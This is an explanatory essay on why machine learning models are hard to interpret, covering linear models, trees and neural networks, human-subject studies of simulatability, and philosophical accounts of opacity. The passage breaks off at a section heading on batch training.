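# What makes a machine learning model hard to interpret, and whether simpler surrogate models help

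## The question and the models it is asked about

Interpretability is a field of machine learning that studies whether and how people can understand the models that computers fit to data. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and American courts consult them on whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Often nobody can explain well why a model produced a particular output, and such a model is usually called a "black box". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a black box as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. Its example of a proprietary one is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States, although only its designers know the formula.

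A company can end secrecy about a model by publishing it, but the model may still be too complicated to interpret. Someone may have every number in a neural network and still be unable to explain one of its outputs. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether it helps to build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one and study that instead.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function that takes in numbers, called input features, and returns a number or a category. An input feature might be an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, from the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, writes this function as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input features, y is the output and θ is the parameters, which are the numbers inside the function that are set during training.

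A designer chooses the general form of f. An algorithm then chooses the parameters θ by comparing the model's outputs with known answers and adjusting θ to reduce the error. One common measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers. For the simplest models, a computer can solve directly for the parameters that minimize this error. For neural networks, it has to approach a good answer gradually, using a procedure called gradient descent. It starts from small random values, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, makes a small change, and repeats. The result depends partly on the random starting values.

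Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, grants that from one point of view deep neural networks are "nothing but parametrized functions" and their learning is nothing but fitting parameters to data. He then asks what, in that case, could be special about them. Much of the answer depends on the form of the function, and most of the debate concerns four forms.

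A **linear model** multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants like this, with income in thousands:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 8 × missed payments

The model's three parameters are 20, 0.5 and −8. An applicant who earns 40 thousand and has missed two payments scores 20 + 0.5 × 40 − 8 × 2 = 24. Each missed payment lowers the score by eight points for every applicant, regardless of income.

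A **decision tree** replaces the sum with a series of tests. For example, a tree might refuse any applicant who has missed more than one payment, and approve the others only if their income is above 25 thousand. The parameters are the feature each test uses, the cut-off it applies, and the output at the end of each branch. Income affects the decision only for some applicants, because anyone with two or more missed payments never reaches the income test. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees for fairly clean tabular data, by which they mean data where every feature is a meaningful predictor on its own, particularly when the features combine in complicated ways.

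An **ensemble** combines the outputs of many models. A random forest may contain several hundred decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and its output is their average or majority vote. Other ensembles build their trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree may be ordinary, but no single tree produces the ensemble's output.

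A **neural network** consists of many small computing units, or neurons. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe what one of these does. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. In their example a neuron has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5, and it receives the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. Up to this point the neuron is a linear model. What it does next depends on the nonlinear function, and the simplest one in common use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

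ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive total passes through unchanged, so 0.87 stays 0.87, and a negative total becomes 0.

Neurons sit in layers. The input features feed the first layer, the outputs of that layer feed the next, and so on up to the output layer. *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains that the layers in between are called hidden layers because the training data show what the output layer should produce but not what the layers before it should. The training algorithm determines what the neurons in those layers do, so no person has to.

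Without the nonlinear function, stacking layers would be pointless. If every neuron passed on only its weighted sum, the next layer would take weighted sums of weighted sums, which are still weighted sums of the original inputs, so a hundred layers would be equivalent to one linear model.

Whether added complexity improves accuracy depends on the data. According to Rudin and colleagues, most algorithms reach about the same accuracy on tabular data, and neural networks generally have no advantage. Neural networks do better than the alternatives on images, sound and text. In an image, for example, a single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a model has to combine thousands of them into something useful.

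### One output, or the model as a whole

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want to understand a single output or the model's general behavior. When a bank uses a model to assess applications, a rejected applicant wants to know why the model gave that output for their application, while the bank's auditor wants to know how the model behaves across all possible applicants.

With the three-parameter linear model, both requests are easy to answer. The applicant lost 16 points for two missed payments, and the auditor can read the formula. The small decision tree is no harder. As models grow, the auditor's request becomes harder to answer than the applicant's. In a balanced decision tree with 1,024 endings, any one applicant passes through only ten tests, but the auditor has to read all 1,023 and work out how they fit together. Someone who understood the whole tree could also answer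 the applicant, but knowing one applicant's ten tests would not help the auditor much.

Rudin and colleagues similarly distinguish models whose full calculations people can understand from models whose predictions people can understand even though they cannot understand the model itself. For most problems with tabular data, they prefer the first kind. Other researchers are satisfied with explanations of single outputs, and some disputes about whether a method "explains" a model depend on whether the speaker wants an explanation of the whole model or of a single output.

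### A neural network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The network comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, and Jurafsky and Martin reproduce it with every weight shown. They add a third ReLU at the output, which does not change the output for the four inputs below. Four weights, all equal to 1, connect the two inputs to the two hidden neurons. The hidden neurons have biases of 0 and −1. The output neuron multiplies the first hidden neuron's value by 1 and the second's by −2, then adds a bias of 0. The network has nine parameters, counting the zeros.

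For the input (1, 1), both hidden neurons receive the sum 1 + 1 = 2. The first has no bias, so it outputs 2. The second subtracts 1 and outputs 1. The network's output is therefore 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. For the input (0, 0), the second neuron's total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

| x1 | x2 | First hidden neuron: ReLU(x1 + x2) | Second hidden neuron: ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output |
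|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", the output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is true. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR. The hidden neurons are also easy to interpret. On these inputs, the first equals the number of true inputs, and the second is 1 only if both are true. The network subtracts two from the first neuron's value when both inputs are true.

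A linear model cannot compute XOR. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise when x1 is 0 and fall when x1 is 1, but a linear model has a single fixed coefficient for x2. *Deep Feedforward Networks* derives the best linear model for these four cases, which outputs 0.5 every time. It is off by 0.5 on each case, so its mean squared error is 0.25.

The network also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, and a reader can say what it does with all of them. Both hidden neurons depend only on the sum s = x1 + x2, so the output does as well:

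- if s is 0 or less, both neurons output 0 and so does the network;
- if s is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is active and the output is s;
- if s is above 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which simplifies to 2 − s.

Plotted against s, the output is flat at first, rises to a peak of 1, and then falls indefinitely. The input (0.5, 0.2) gives 0.7, and (3, 1) gives −2. The three lines above describe the network completely, so they explain both its individual outputs and its general behavior. For example, (1, 1) gives 0 because the second neuron subtracts the 2 that the first one supplied. A reader can therefore fully understand this network, although it is nonlinear and has a hidden layer.

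The weights in this example were picked by hand, however, and the textbook notes that gradient descent would usually not find such clean whole numbers. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's two incoming weights by 0.37 and dividing its outgoing weight by 0.37 changes the weights from 1, 1 and 1 to 0.37, 0.37 and roughly 2.70. Apart from rounding, the network still computes the same function, but the first neuron no longer outputs a count, and a reader would need longer to work out what it is for.

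### From nine parameters to trillions

The largest language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, combine the same kinds of ingredients on a much larger scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The company's Kimi announcement shows a stack of layers built from weighted sums and nonlinear functions. The model also uses attention, which lets the calculation for one word draw on the other words in the text. Most of the parameters sit in 896 blocks, or "experts", of which the model activates only 16 at a time. 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese-language account of the model's training, puts the number of parameters used for each token (a word or a piece of one) at about 104 billion. By the same account, the full set of parameters takes up about 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each.

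Other recent models are on a similar scale to Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro model with 3T parameters* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in October that its successor has about 3 trillion parameters. The same month, the French company Mistral put a model with 1 trillion parameters online for anyone to download, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimi K3 has about 300 billion times as many parameters as the XOR network, and nobody can write down its behaviour in three lines.

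People usually attribute the difficulty of interpreting a model to its number of parameters, its nonlinearity or its opacity. Those who blame the number of parameters argue that a person can check nine but cannot keep track of a million, let alone trillions. Those who blame nonlinearity argue that an input feature no longer has one fixed effect, as a missed payment does in the bank's formula, so a list of coefficients cannot summarize the model. Opacity is a less clear explanation, because some writers use the word for a cause of the difficulty and others for the difficulty itself. Another possible cause is that nobody decided what each hidden neuron would stand for, whereas somebody chose a column in the bank's data to stand for income.

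One popular response to a model that is hard to interpret is to keep using it and train a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to imitate its outputs. For example, a bank might train a short decision tree on the outputs of its neural network and show the tree to the auditor.

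## What "interpretable" means, and how well people can follow simple models

A bank that shows its auditor a short decision tree assumes that the auditor can read it. Machine learning researchers often call short trees and linear models interpretable, but many never define the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable while using the term for several different ideas, three of which he described as kinds of transparency.

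### Three kinds of transparency

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. In Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He suggests that a person should be able to take the input features and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in "reasonable" time.

Decomposability means that each part of the model (every input feature, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. In the bank's formula, for instance, the −8 means that a missed payment subtracts 8 points.

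Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Researchers understand how a linear model's error changes with its parameters, and they can prove that training will arrive at a single best solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could offer a comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, although their training procedures clearly worked.

The bank's formula is transparent in all three ways. The XOR network comes close, because anyone can do its arithmetic and both hidden neurons have a clear meaning on inputs of 0 and 1. Rescaling the first neuron by 0.37 makes the arithmetic slightly more tedious and leaves that neuron's weights without an obvious explanation, so the network is still simulatable but less decomposable. Neither version is algorithmically transparent, because gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find its weights.

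Lipton points out that human beings fail all three tests. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant, but nobody can step through the calculation in her brain. Lipton classes such reasons separately, as post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without revealing how the decision was made. He puts surrogate models in the same category.

Researchers still use Lipton's three terms, though not always with his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, calls a model algorithmically transparent if people can fully inspect the mathematical path from input to output. One of its examples is the nearest-neighbour method, which bases each prediction on the most similar stored cases. Taken literally, this definition would also include any neural network with published parameters, whereas Lipton used deep networks as his example of models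 that lack algorithmic transparency.

### Interpretable to whom, and in how much time

Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but says human cognition is limited enough that people's estimates of it would differ by only several orders of magnitude. Whatever the limit, a large enough linear model, decision tree or list of rules will exceed it. He concludes that none of these types is interpretable in itself, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree.

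Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Interpretability therefore depends partly on how much time and experience the person has. A doctor at a bedside has to understand a model's output quickly, while a scientist studying a large dataset may have days. An expert can also treat something as one familiar idea when a beginner has to piece it together. They argue that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no interpretation, either because errors have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works.

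In a small survey from August 2026, *How Simple Can It Get?*, researchers reduced equations for financial decisions to shorter equations, then to rules and scorecards, and showed them to 36 people. The respondents found the simplified versions easier, but the version they preferred for practical use varied with their professional background. The survey recorded stated preferences, so it does not show which version would lead to better decisions.

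Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by how close they come to real use:

- Application-grounded tests put the intended users to work on the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help while researchers count their errors. Such tests give the strongest evidence and cost the most.
- Human-grounded tests give people a simplified task, often with members of the public in place of experts. In forward simulation, participants receive an input and have to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they have to say what would need to change for the output to be different.
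- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero coefficients.

In a typical human-grounded test, from *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and had to work out which move the tree would output. Functionally-grounded tests are far easier to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them appropriate mainly where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model or the measure.

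### Simple models that are hard to interpret

A linear model that scores applicants on 1,000 input features needs 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions for each score. At ten seconds a step, a person would take about five and a half hours to score one applicant, so the model is hardly simulatable. It remains decomposable, because each coefficient gives the change in the output when its feature rises by one unit. Anyone who already has an applicant's score can update it for one more missed payment with one multiplication and one addition.

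In *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of why some models are easier to understand than others, Räz (2024) agrees with Lipton that people may lose their overall grasp of a linear model with many coefficients, even if they understand how linear models work in general. A common remedy is lasso regression, a training method that sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero.

A linear model can also be short and still mislead its reader, because each coefficient depends on which other features the model includes. Lipton mentions that flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also takes account of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that a town has 1,000 young and 1,000 old residents, and that 20% of the young and 80% of the old get vaccinated. Suppose also that the risk of flu, in percent,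 is exactly

risk = 8 + 12 × old − 6 × vaccinated

where "old" and "vaccinated" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Vaccination lowers everyone's risk by six points. Among the 1,000 vaccinated residents, 200 are young with a risk of 2% and 800 are old with a risk of 14%, which makes 116 expected cases. Among the 1,000 unvaccinated, 800 are young with a risk of 8% and 200 are old with a risk of 20%, which makes 104. A linear model that knows only who got vaccinated will therefore be

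risk = 10.4 + 1.2 × vaccinated

The coefficient of vaccination has changed from −6 to +1.2, although the residents and the vaccine are the same. The shorter model is easier to simulate, but a reader who takes its coefficient as the effect of the vaccine will draw the wrong conclusion.

Räz accepts that this is a real problem but classifies it differently, distinguishing between understanding a model and using it to understand the world. The coefficient of +1.2 correctly describes the shorter model, which does output a higher risk for vaccinated people. The mistake is to treat it as a fact about vaccines. The distinction is sound. Understanding the model is enough for an auditor who only wants to predict its outputs, but a doctor deciding whom to vaccinate also needs to know what vaccines do.

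If two features overlap completely, their coefficients are not unique. Suppose the bank's data contain income in two identical columns. Their coefficients could be 0.5 and 0, 0.25 and 0.25, or 3 and −2.5, and every applicant would get the same score. The last pair appears to penalize income in one column. There is also no guarantee of a single best solution here, even though that guarantee is Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency.

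Features themselves can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a data scientist replaces income and debt with a single rescaled mixture of the two. A tree that splits on whether this quantity exceeds 0.31 is easy to follow, but a rejected applicant would learn little from it. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) therefore separates the interpretability of a model's structure from that of its variables, and requires both. According to Lipton, linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data. In such a comparison, the network's inputs are more meaningful than the linear model's. Lipton cites a case in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by giving up decomposability.

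Lipton notes that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the time needed to use it, and he suggests dividing simulatability into two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to produce a single output. The balanced tree with 1,023 tests is simulatable only in the second sense, because each applicant faces just ten of them. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) limits its trees to a depth of six, and therefore to at most 63 tests, to keep them interpretable.

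Increasing size reduces a tree's interpretability more than a linear model's, and Räz explains why. A linear model responds to a given change in the same way everywhere, so someone who understands it at one point understands it at every point. In a tree, understanding the branch for applicants with two missed payments doesn't help a reader understand the branch for applicants with none, so the reader has to start from the whole structure and work down. Räz also observes that a tree allowed to grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so he calls only small trees interpretable.

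Collections of rules have a similar weakness. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined three methods that add up the contributions of many short rules. Each rule was readable alone, but several could apply to the same case, sometimes using the same features and making contributions with opposite signs. No single rule then showed the overall effect of those features on the prediction, so working out how the model reached one prediction could take considerable mental effort.

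### Tracing a model by hand

Several experiments have tested these arguments by measuring where people struggle. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2019) is the largest direct comparison of model types described here. Its 1,000 participants, recruited online, each ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by hand. Logistic regression is a linear model with a final step that converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and in this study a result of at least 0.5 meant "yes".

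The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two, four or eight dimensions, so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. They drew the tree as a flow chart and turned the other two models into worksheets that told participants what to multiply and add. Participants worked out one output, then learned that one input had changed slightly and had to give the new output. Their earlier calculations stayed on the screen for the two arithmetic models. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would succeed half the time. The analysis covered the 930 people who said they had done their best and who passed a simple addition question.

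| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did best with the tree, as most researchers would expect, but almost a quarter of them failed to follow this simple flow chart to its end. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the neural network was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the input changed, because participants still did better than chance with logistic regression, while their success rate with the neural network was statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

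Friedler and colleagues also counted the elementary operations that a computer performs to run each model on each input. In one of their trees, reaching an answer five levels down took 17 operations, and ten levels down took 32. People needed more time as the count rose on both the original and the changed input, although on the changed input the pattern was clearest for trees. Their accuracy clearly fell as the count rose only for trees. The counts for logistic regression and neural networks did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of operation count from that of model type. The results also depend on the worksheets, since a better layout might have helped.

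In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked which features of a rule set slow people down. They wrote rules by hand about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, again so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people across six experiments but excluded all but 367, mostly for failing the practice questions, so the accuracy rates describe people who could already do the task.

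The rule sets ranged from two to ten lines and varied in how often they repeated a condition and how many new concepts they introduced. A new concept is a combination of conditions, such as "rainy or windy", that the rules reuse. Each new concept added about six seconds to the average response time, and each extra line added about one second. Repeating a condition had no statistically significant effect on response time. The researchers were surprised that participants answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time than when the rules named it and referred back to it. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

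Functionally-grounded tests can therefore mislead. A researcher who scored rule sets by their number of lines would rate a short set with five newly defined terms as simple, although the terms would slow a reader down more than the lines would. Lage and colleagues also found that participants were slower and less accurate when they had to say whether a change to the input would change whether a recommendation was correct than when they had to work out a recommendation. Friedler and colleagues had likewise found that people had difficulty with hypothetical changes when using the neural network.

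### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, that tested whether seeing a model's coefficients helps people notice when the model goes wrong. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers made the two-feature and eight-feature versions give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so that mainly the presentation differed.

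The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Near the end, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model badly overpriced this apartment because it added $350,000 for every bathroom.

| Model shown | Average error when guessing the model's prediction | Average estimate for the overpriced apartment |
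|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

Seeing a model's coefficients helped people predict its output when there were two coefficients. When there were eight, people who saw them did worse than people who saw none. The negative coefficient for the total number of rooms may have been especially confusing. It was negative because the total number of rooms is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

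People with a visible model corrected less of its error on the overpriced apartment than people with a hidden one. The researchers had expected the opposite. The effect recurred in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, but not in a third with 1,000, in which participants estimated all the apartment prices themselves before they saw the model.

The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they tested a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Without the message, the average estimates were $1.43 million with a visible model and $1.32 million with a hidden one. With the message, both were $1.27 million. This is consistent with distraction, although the experiments did not record what people looked at or thought about. The result also means that the harm came from a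 particular way of presenting the model and that a one-line warning could remove it.

The researchers, who were specialists deliberately looking for a fault, saw from the coefficients that the model gave bathrooms too much weight, and they designed the misleading apartment to exploit this. Seeing the same coefficients did not help members of the public notice the fault while pricing apartments. This strongly supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that interpretability depends on the user and the task.

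More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people used a forecasting model with different levels of transparency. Those who received no explanation of the model reported understanding it best, but those who saw its components and could not adjust them made the smallest errors. How well people think they understand a model is evidently a poor guide to how well they use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted demand for bikes, and those who saw plots of how a transparent model used each feature made smaller errors on average than those with a black box. This comparison was descriptive, so it is weaker evidence than the apartment experiments. Still, it suggests that plots may help where a list of coefficients does not.

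### Following a calculation and understanding it

Most of these experiments measure whether people can work out a model's output, which arguably has little to do with understanding the model. Given enough time, a person with a calculator and a worksheet could run a neural network of any size without learning anything about what it does. Similarly, some participants completed the neural network's worksheet but then could not say what a small change would do.

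Räz takes a stricter standard from the philosophy of science. On one account he uses, people grasp a model to the extent that they can anticipate the qualitative consequences of a change without calculating. On another, they grasp it to the extent that they can manipulate it and infer what would happen if things were different. The clerk fails both tests, but a reader of the bank's formula passes because they can see without arithmetic that another missed payment lowers the score.

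*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026) found that people who could predict an AI system's decisions could not always state the rule behind them. The experiment tested explanations of the system, not a model that people read directly. Among participants who received fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Of these, only 12 could state the rule, while nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. In a group whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule, but nine of them predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. The samples are small, and the researchers warn that some of the mismatch may come from the difficulty of scoring short written answers.

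Simulatability is therefore not enough for understanding, and it isn't strictly necessary either. Nobody can run the linear model with 1,000 coefficients by hand in reasonable time, but anyone who knows its form can say exactly how its output responds to a change in any one feature. Tracing a calculation is still useful. Friedler and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score. The lawyer can check that the court's software calculated the score correctly just by tracing the calculation. Finding out whether a client of another race would have received a different score requires working out what happens when an input changes.

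Lipton concluded from the variety of meanings that "interpretability" was ill-defined. Räz agrees that there are many ways to understand a model but rejects that conclusion. He compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, one can state precisely what a person understands about a particular model.

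Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree. In his account, it tends to fall as a model takes in more input features, grows larger, responds to individual features in more complicated curves, or contains more complicated interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Deep neural networks are hard to interpret in all four respects. He doubts that anyone can combine the four into a single score, because they trade off against one another. In the bank's small decision tree, the effect of income depends on the number of missed payments. The linear formula has no such interaction, but the tree is still easy to read.

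## Opacity: a cause of the difficulty or a name for it

Räz's list of what makes a model hard to interpret includes size and interactions but not opacity, although people often give opacity as the reason nobody can explain a neural network. Whether opacity can be the reason depends on which of the word's several meanings they intend.

### What researchers call opacity

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) draws on Burrell (2016), who separated three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep an algorithm secret. The people who look at it may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the algorithm may handle so many quantities at once, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that even experts with full access cannot follow it.

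In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel describes three things that skilled people with full access to a system may still not know. They may not know the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. They may know the algorithm but not how the program's code carries it out. Or they may understand both but not know what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Suppose the bank publishes its scoring formula, and one night its software reads blank entries for missed payments as zeros. Someone who knows the algorithm still can't explain that night's scores without knowing about the blanks.

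Creel argues that people lack knowledge of a neural network's algorithm. Someone could trace an image through every neuron of a smaller network and still not know why the network classifies images successfully, or how much each neuron contributes. Researchers understand the training procedure but not the rules it produced.

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives an influential definition of opacity. Under this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Humphreys considers most simulations essentially opaque to us because they involve more steps than any group of humans could check.

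Because the definition requires a person to know every relevant element, a process is opaque both to someone who has forgotten one coefficient out of a thousand and to someone who has never seen the model. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which would separate the two cases. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. Humphreys treats opacity as a relation between a process and a person, but Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that the word may also refer to a property of the AI system itself, and that people who worry about opacity may be worrying about different problems.

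Boge distinguishes how a neural network learns from what it has learned, and holds that either can be opaque. His evidence is that researchers can study one while ignoring the other. One group tracked how the amount of information that the hidden layers carried about the inputs and the correct outputs changed during training. They used arbitrary patterns of dots because the subject matter made no difference. Particle physicists did the reverse, finding out what a network relied on without studying how its weights changed during training. Using simulated data about a hypothetical new particle, they removed the information about one physical quantity at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In one case, removing both the particle's mass and a quantity related to the angles of its decay products reduced the network to guessing.

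In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) defines two kinds of opacity that roughly follow the same division. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives its outputs for its inputs, and training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters. Søgaard compares this to a doctor explaining a cancer diagnosis, who might point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumor or say that earlier patients with identical symptoms had cancer.

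### A circular explanation

The claim that neural networks are hard to explain because they are opaque depends on two premises, that neural networks are opaque and that opacity makes a model hard to explain. The claim is informative only if both premises are true for the same meaning of "opaque" and that meaning is not simply "hard to explain".

If "opaque" means inference-opaque, large networks are opaque, but the other premise is true by definition, because an inference-opaque model is one whose outputs experts cannot explain in general. The claim is then uninformative, since it amounts to saying that experts cannot explain neural networks because experts cannot explain them. Søgaard and Grote avoid this circularity by using "opacity" for the difficulty and then looking for its causes. Grote names the number of parameters as the common cause, and adds nonlinearity and the model's lack of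 explicit knowledge about the subject.

If "opaque" means secret, opacity is a cause of the difficulty. An applicant cannot explain a score from the bank's three-parameter formula if the bank refuses to reveal it, and publishing the formula would solve the problem. COMPAS is secret in the same way. But many neural networks, such as Mistral's Large 4, are public, and Søgaard notes that a computer could in theory print every calculation inside one. Secrecy therefore cannot be what makes these published networks hard to explain.

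Lack of skill also fails to explain why a network is hard to interpret. It may be why an applicant cannot read the network's code, but the engineers who wrote the code cannot explain the network's outputs either.

Humphreys defines opacity as a lack of knowledge of particular elements, which seems to avoid the circle, but the definition doesn't explain why people lack that knowledge. If the relevant elements are the weights of a published network, anyone can look up any one of them, but there are too many to learn in a lifetime, so the real explanation is the number of parameters. If the relevant elements also include what each hidden neuron responds to, a person could know every weight and still lack some of the relevant knowledge.

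Some writers use "opacity" to mean that nobody has assigned a meaning to the variables in a network's hidden layers. This version is not circular, and it applies to published networks as well as secret ones. But it is a separate hypothesis about why networks are hard to interpret, and it needs its own evidence. The training data for the XOR network did not specify what its hidden neurons should represent, yet they are easy to interpret on inputs of 0 and 1.

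### Adding one property at a time

To find the causes of opacity, Søgaard takes a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, adds one property of neural networks, and asks whether the result is opaque. If it is, that property is sufficient for opacity. He does not start from a neural network and remove properties, because the network may be opaque for several reasons at once. He compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. The book would still be hard to read with shorter sentences, but it would be wrong to conclude that the long ones had not made it harder.

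He applies the test to five properties:

| Property | What it means | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | The model calculates with values on a continuous scale | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The output is not a weighted sum of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | The model relies on parameters without a defined meaning | No | No |
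| Incrementality | Training uses small batches of data in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order is guaranteed not to matter |

The test is a thought experiment in which Søgaard himself judges whether each modified model is still transparent, citing what other researchers say about similar models. His judgments are therefore most convincing where readers can check the modified model themselves, as they can with continuity.

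### Continuous values

People are arguably better at reasoning with separate categories than with continuous quantities, and several philosophers and computer scientists have blamed the opacity of neural networks on their continuous values. If that were the cause, engineers could make a network transparent by restricting its values to 0 and 1.

Søgaard's main counterexample is naive Bayes, a simple classifier that works with probabilities. Suppose half of a bank's past borrowers defaulted. Of those who defaulted, 60% had previously missed a payment, compared with 20% of those who repaid. For a new applicant who has missed a payment, the classifier multiplies 0.5 by 0.6 to get 0.3 for default, and 0.5 by 0.2 to get 0.1 for repayment. The probability of default is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Each further feature adds one multiplication to each calculation. All these numbers lie on a continuous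 scale, yet researchers generally regard small naive Bayes models as transparent.

A critic might reply that probabilities are a special case because people have everyday intuitions about them. Søgaard answers with the perceptron, an early neural network that outputs "yes" when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve turns the perceptron into logistic regression, whose output people can read as a probability. The intuitions that help with naive Bayes may therefore also help with other linear models. He also describes a decision tree that puts everyone taller than five feet and older than 15 in one group and everyone else in another. The tree is easy to understand even though height and age are continuous.

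The tree is the better answer, because it involves no probabilities. The bank's linear formula supports the same conclusion, because an auditor can see how each extra thousand of income changes the score, even though income is continuous. Continuous values may make a model more laborious to follow. In the experiment by Friedler and colleagues, people followed flow charts more accurately than arithmetic worksheets, although the models differed in other ways too. But a laborious model is not necessarily opaque, and restricting a trillion weights to two values each would not reduce the number of weights.

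### Training on one batch after another

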